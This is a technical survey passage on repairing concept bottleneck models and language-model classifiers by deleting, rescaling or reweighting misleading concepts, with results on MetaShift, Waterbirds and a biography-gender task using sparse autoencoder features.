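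Researchers could train the encoder once on birds with planted backgrounds and an incomplete concept list, then freeze it. They would round its scores to 2, 4, 16 and 256 levels, fitting a new label predictor each time. If one of the cutoffs is always 0.5, concept accuracy stays the same and only the amount of extra information changes. They would test every version on familiar images and on images with reshuffled backgrounds.

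If the extra information is mostly about the bird, finer scores should raise accuracy on both test sets. If it is mostly about the background, they should raise accuracy on the familiar images and lower it on the reshuffled ones. In Cai and colleagues' test, the soft CBM beat the hard one by 1.7 points on ordinary photographs and by 2.8 on photographs with new backgrounds, so the leakage there may have been mostly harmless. But the two models had separately trained encoders, and their training data had no planted link between bird and background that leakage could have carried.

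## Can a model be repaired by deleting or editing concepts?

Deleting a misleading concept can sometimes repair a model, but it usually recovers only part of the accuracy lost under distribution shift. In some concept models, it greatly reduces accuracy on the groups where the model was already least accurate. Retraining after the deletion works better, especially if the retraining also weakens the link between the deleted concept and the label in the training data. The largest improvement was in a small language model from which people deleted features that an algorithm had discovered.

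A correction at test time changes the answer for only one photograph, so the model can make the same mistake on the next. If a user instead deletes "dog" from the rule for recognizing tables, the change applies to every later image.

### Editing the weights

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) first demonstrated that a model can be repaired by deleting or editing concepts. For each concept, a linear classifier is trained on 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, to find the concept's direction in a trained network's activations. A linear model then predicts the label from the concepts, using a weight for each concept and class that a user can edit.

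Suppose that every table in the training images had a dog nearby, and that "table" ended up with a weight of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "leg". Pruning sets the 3 to zero. The remaining weights then add up to 3 instead of 6, so "table" may lose to other classes even in clear pictures of tables. A second version of the edit makes up for this by multiplying each remaining positive weight by

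$$1 + \frac{\text{sum of deleted weights}}{\text{sum of remaining weights}},$$

which here is 2, so "wood" gets 4 and "leg" gets 2.

They tested both edits in ten scenarios from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what appears together. In one, all training images of tables include a dog and the test images don't. The researchers deleted the concept that they knew to be misleading. Average accuracies on the shifted images, in percent, were:

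| Model | Unedited | Concept deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM with side channel | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Deletion alone improved the plain model by 3 points, and rescaling raised the gain to 9, nearly half the gain from fine-tuning on shifted images. The edit needed no new images and no training.

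In practice, people may not know which concept is misleading. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning edited models for nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without seeing the model's accuracy. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, while a program that could check each deletion against the shifted data reached 74.0%. All 30 volunteers improved their models on average across the scenarios, but only 8 did so in every scenario.

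### What the side channel keeps

Deleting "dog" from the concept rule doesn't change the side channel, which learned from the same photographs of tables with dogs. In the controlled test, the side channel reduced editing's gain from 9.3 points to 5.8. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this kind of design as keeping the original network's performance but reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

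In the user study, however, the side channel made almost no difference (9.4 points against 9.9). This may be because the two experiments used different concept lists. On CIFAR-100, the side channel added 16 points to a model with the kind of list used in the controlled test, but only 9 points to a model with CLIP concepts, the kind used in the user study. A better list leaves less for the side channel to learn, so the side channel may also retain less of a deleted concept.

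### Why deletion can backfire

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reran the MetaShift test with six shifts and got a worse result. Deleting the misleading concepts lowered a linear CBM's average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1%. The paper's own model, which replaces each linear weight with a curve extracted from an ensemble of decision trees, lost less accuracy, dropping from 84.8% to 83.1%. The remaining weights were not rescaled in either model.

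In one of these shifts, beds mostly appear with cats in training and with dogs at test. The linear model recognized 78% of the test beds before "cat" was deleted and none afterwards. The paper concludes that the model had relied entirely on the shortcut. But the unedited model recognized most beds with a dog on them, so it can't have needed an actual cat.

A more likely explanation is that deletion removes a constant along with the cue. If s is the score for "cat", s̄ its average and w its weight for "bed", the concept contributes

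$$w\,s = w\,\bar s + w\,(s - \bar s).$$

Only the last term depends on the photograph. CLIP scores typically lie between about 0.1 and 0.3, so they don't fall to zero when a concept is absent. Suppose "cat" scores 0.25 with a cat and 0.15 without one, and has a weight of 40 for the class "bed". Deleting it then lowers the score for "bed" by 10 points when there is a cat and by 6 when there isn't, while unedited classes keep their scores. Fixing the concept's score at its average would remove the cue without this penalty. Rescaling the other weights roughly compensates for the penalty, which may be why it tripled the gain in the original experiment.

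The same paper's results on Waterbirds fit this explanation. The researchers sorted the concepts that their model used into bird concepts, such as "duck-like body", and background concepts, such as "harbor" and "tree". Accuracies by group, in percent, were:

| Version | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 58.0 | 34.9 | 99.6 | 89.3 |
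| Background concepts deleted | 97.7 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 36.1 |
| Retrained on bird concepts only | 68.1 | 41.3 | 98.9 | 82.7 |
| Retrained on background concepts only | 47.6 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 90.0 |

Deletion made the model answer "landbird" far more often, whatever the background. This improved accuracy on landbirds on water but greatly reduced it on both groups of waterbirds. Retraining the label predictor on the bird concepts restored the balance between the two answers and improved accuracy on both mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

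For the linear CBM, the paper reports that deletion left 0% accuracy on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matched ones, and calls the result a trivial predictor. A model would get these scores if it always predicted the bird type from the background. A model that always gave the same answer would instead get every landbird right and every waterbird wrong, or the reverse, so the row probably contains an error.

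The retrained model used only bird concepts but still recognized twice as many waterbirds on water as on land, so the scores for those concepts must depend on the background. The scores for the background concepts seem to depend on the birds as well, since a model that used only those concepts got 23% of waterbirds on land right, and it should have got almost none if they reflected only the scenery.

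Deleting concepts can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the researchers looked for concepts that were clearly unrelated to the class they supported, such as "feline" for frogs. Deleting 13 of these from the linear model lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. Their own model had only five, and deleting them lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. A concept whose name seems unrelated to the class can still carry information that the model needs, as one would expect when concept scores leak.

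### Turning marked concepts into training weights

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting concepts isn't enough to repair a model. The remaining concepts may still contain some of the deleted information, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concepts may never have learned good substitutes. Ordinary retraining doesn't solve this, because the shortcut still helps the model fit the biased training data.

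Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to find out which training images break the misleading link. A person first marks the concepts that seem irrelevant to the task. The model's scores v for those concepts then serve as a rough label of, say, how much water each image shows. To weight the images, the method makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels y, so that v no longer predicts y. It trains a classifier to tell the copy from the original. If η is the classifier's estimate that an image's pair (y, v) comes from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight

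$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}, \qquad\text{which for an ideal classifier equals}\qquad \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid v)}.$$

A waterbird in front of trees gets a large weight because few images with that background show waterbirds. On Waterbirds, we can compare the average weights from one participant's feedback with the weights that exact background labels would give:

| Group | Training images | Weight with exact labels | CBDebug's average weight |
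|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug puts the groups' weights in the right order, but its weights on the rare groups are only about half as large as they should be. Before weighting, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. CBDebug's weights change these shares to about 88% and 39%. With exact labels, both shares would be 74%, so the background would no longer predict the class.

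A final step alters images that have low weights. For PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are recurring image patches, it pastes in patches that show the deleted concepts. For the post-hoc CBM, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of a deleted concept. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on a lake. The class label stays the same. The researchers then fine-tune all of PIP-Net, but only the label predictor of the post-hoc CBM.

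### What retraining gained

Six graduate students in computer science marked concepts for both models on Waterbirds and on a MetaShift task with cats and dogs, where the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Version | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
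| Original | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deleted, ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Reweighting only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 86.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion raised PIP-Net's scores by about 2.5 points but lowered the post-hoc CBM's by 11 or 12. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the models differ because PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts and the post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30, so each deletion removes a larger part of the post-hoc CBM's rule. CBDebug raised PIP-Net's scores by 7.5 and 4.9 points and the post-hoc CBM's by 26.1 and 4.8.

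Reweighting alone produced slightly more than the 26-point gain, so altering the images added nothing in this case. Results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With two classes, 51.9% on the worst group is about what guessing would give. The repaired model had mostly stopped being systematically wrong, much like KnoBo on X-rays with a reversed cue.

After ordinary retraining, the post-hoc CBM relied on new background concepts in place of the deleted ones. For example, when participants deleted concepts such as "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the retrained model relied on "water". This was possible because participants saw only the concepts the model was using, out of a list of over 500. Someone who wants to exclude background concepts should review the whole list before training.

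People also disagreed about what to delete. Two participants who reviewed the same post-hoc CBM agreed on only 51% of concepts on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift, compared with 98% and 82% for PIP-Net's image patches. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 marked the concepts to delete, and CBDebug used those marks to repair the model. On CelebA, where sex is a misleading cue for hair color, this raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin images with distracting rulers and ink marks, AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, which is still close to guessing.

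### Methods that need no concepts

Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with two methods that identify difficult images automatically, JTT and Learning from Failure (LfF). LfF trains one network to exaggerate easy cues, then trains a second with more weight on the images that are hard for the first. With PIP-Net, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 71.7% on Waterbirds and 51.9% on MetaShift, no better than the original model's. LfF reached 75.4% and 56.0%, and CBDebug reached 79.4% and 57.3%. CBDebug's lead over LfF is about one standard deviation on Waterbirds and less than that on MetaShift.

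The researchers tuned JTT and LfF without any group labels, which is fair to CBDebug but shows JTT at its weakest. JTT did much better on Waterbirds when it had a validation set labeled by background, though with a different network, so someone who can label such a set may do better without concepts. An advantage of marking concepts is that a person decides which cues are misleading and can keep one that will still hold where the model will be used.

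Reweighting also needs at least a few images that break the link. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, there would be no such images to give more weight. Deletion doesn't need such examples, and the main experiment with language models tests it without them.

### Deleting features from a language model

In language models, researchers mostly discover concepts first and let people judge them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

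$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active it is, b is a constant and ε(x) is what the dictionary fails to capture. A person guesses what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such features to repair a linear classifier that labels people as professors or nurses based on short biographies. The classifier's inputs were activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

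Their method, SHIFT, first estimates which features affect the classifier's answers most, by approximating how each answer would change if the feature were set to zero. This gave 67 features. The researchers inspected each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero inside the language model. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. The table gives the results in percent. The gender column shows how often the answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means no connection:

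| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Features deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features deleted, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Deleting features tripled worst-group accuracy, and retraining brought it within 3 points of a classifier trained on balanced data. The second row shows a concept layer for text, adapted from the 2023 X-ray model by Yan and colleagues. Its classifier receives only the similarities between the language model's representation and a set of concept vectors. This raised worst-group accuracy 43 points above the original classifier's, even though the misleading link held in every training example. The concept layer still let through more gender information than SHIFT did.

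Deletion probably worked better here than in the post-hoc CBM because it left most of the network in place. The classifier could still use the other 12 features and everything else in the activations, whereas a post-hoc CBM with 20 concepts may have little left after losing ten. Retraining on biased data also did no harm this time. Gender was no longer easy to read from the activations, so the classifier couldn't easily switch to a substitute, as the bird model did with "water".

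Marks and colleagues also tried deleting 55 individual neurons instead of features, picking them by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. This reached only 41.5% accuracy on the worst group, although it used labels that SHIFT didn't have. The choice of features mattered too. Choosing 55 features automatically from the same balanced data matched the human choice on average accuracy (88.5%) but did worse on the worst group (62.9%).

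The experiment covers one task with two professions, and the people who designed it also judged the features. They had to judge 67 features for a single simple classifier, so doing the same for a model with many uses would be a lot of work.

### When the feature itself doesn't transfer

Deletion can't help if the right feature stops working on the new data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found this problem in Gemma-2-9B, a much larger language model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its sparse features and compared them with logistic regression on the raw activations. On the eight tasks that had shifted test data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, the probes on sparse features often did worse than logistic regression.

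One task was to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. It activated on the English phrase but not at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation, so a person who reviewed the features would have kept it.

The researchers also tested whether misleading features caused the losses. For three tasks, they took the eight strongest features, had a language model rank them by relevance, and dropped the least relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. For the third task, recognizing politicians, the paper reports that dropping features increased the AUROC by 0.077, but it concludes that the task needs all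 eight, so the change was probably a decrease. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so most of the problem was in recognizing the concept, which a better choice of features can't fix.

Descriptions of discovered features can also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who used descriptions to decide which features were irrelevant would delete the best one for the task. In a concept layer with human labels, the person who chose the concept also names it, although the unit may not represent that concept.

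Features can still help people find a misleading cue. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found this cue by running an ordinary logistic regression on a large body of text and looking at where it was most active.

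### Can anyone remove just one concept?

A common objection to all of these edits is that you can find a concept in a network without knowing how to remove it alone. Koh and colleagues raised a version of this objection in 2020, writing that even when a probe predicts a concept well from a network's activations, it remains unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes.

A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that one number in a language model's activations records gender (+1 for women, −1 for men) and another records profession (+1 for nurses, −1 for professors), with equal noise in both. A researcher trains a probe for gender on biographies of female nurses and male professors. The two numbers always agree, so the best probe gives them equal weight and its direction is their sum. Removing that direction leaves only the difference:

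| Person | Gender | Profession | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Male professor | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Female professor | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Male nurse | −1 | +1 | −2 |

This leaves nothing in the training data that distinguishes nurses from professors, so a retrained classifier has nothing to learn from. It also fails to remove all the gender information, because the gender of everyone in the two mismatched groups can still be read from the remaining number.

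The damage comes from the data used to find the direction. If the probe had been trained on people of both genders in both professions, it would have given the second number no weight, and removing its direction would have removed only gender. Post-hoc CBMs can avoid the problem this way because they can learn "dog" from a separate set of images in which dogs don't always appear with tables. Sparse autoencoders avoid it by finding features without the task's labels. Reweighting avoids it by changing how much each example counts, without editing the activations.

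The experiment with biographies suggests that deletion can remove enough of a concept in practice. After gender was deleted, the classifier's predictions matched gender only 54% of the time, while its accuracy on professions rose by 27 points. Retraining was a fairly demanding test because gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data. If much usable information about gender had survived, the classifier should have relied on it again, but after retraining its predictions matched gender only 52% of the time.

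The language model may still represent gender after this edit. The dictionaries left between 1 and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and SHIFT can't delete what they miss. A different classifier on the same activations might still detect gender. Anyone who edits a model this way should repeat the gender check after each retraining, which requires at least a small test set with examples where the cue would predict the wrong label.
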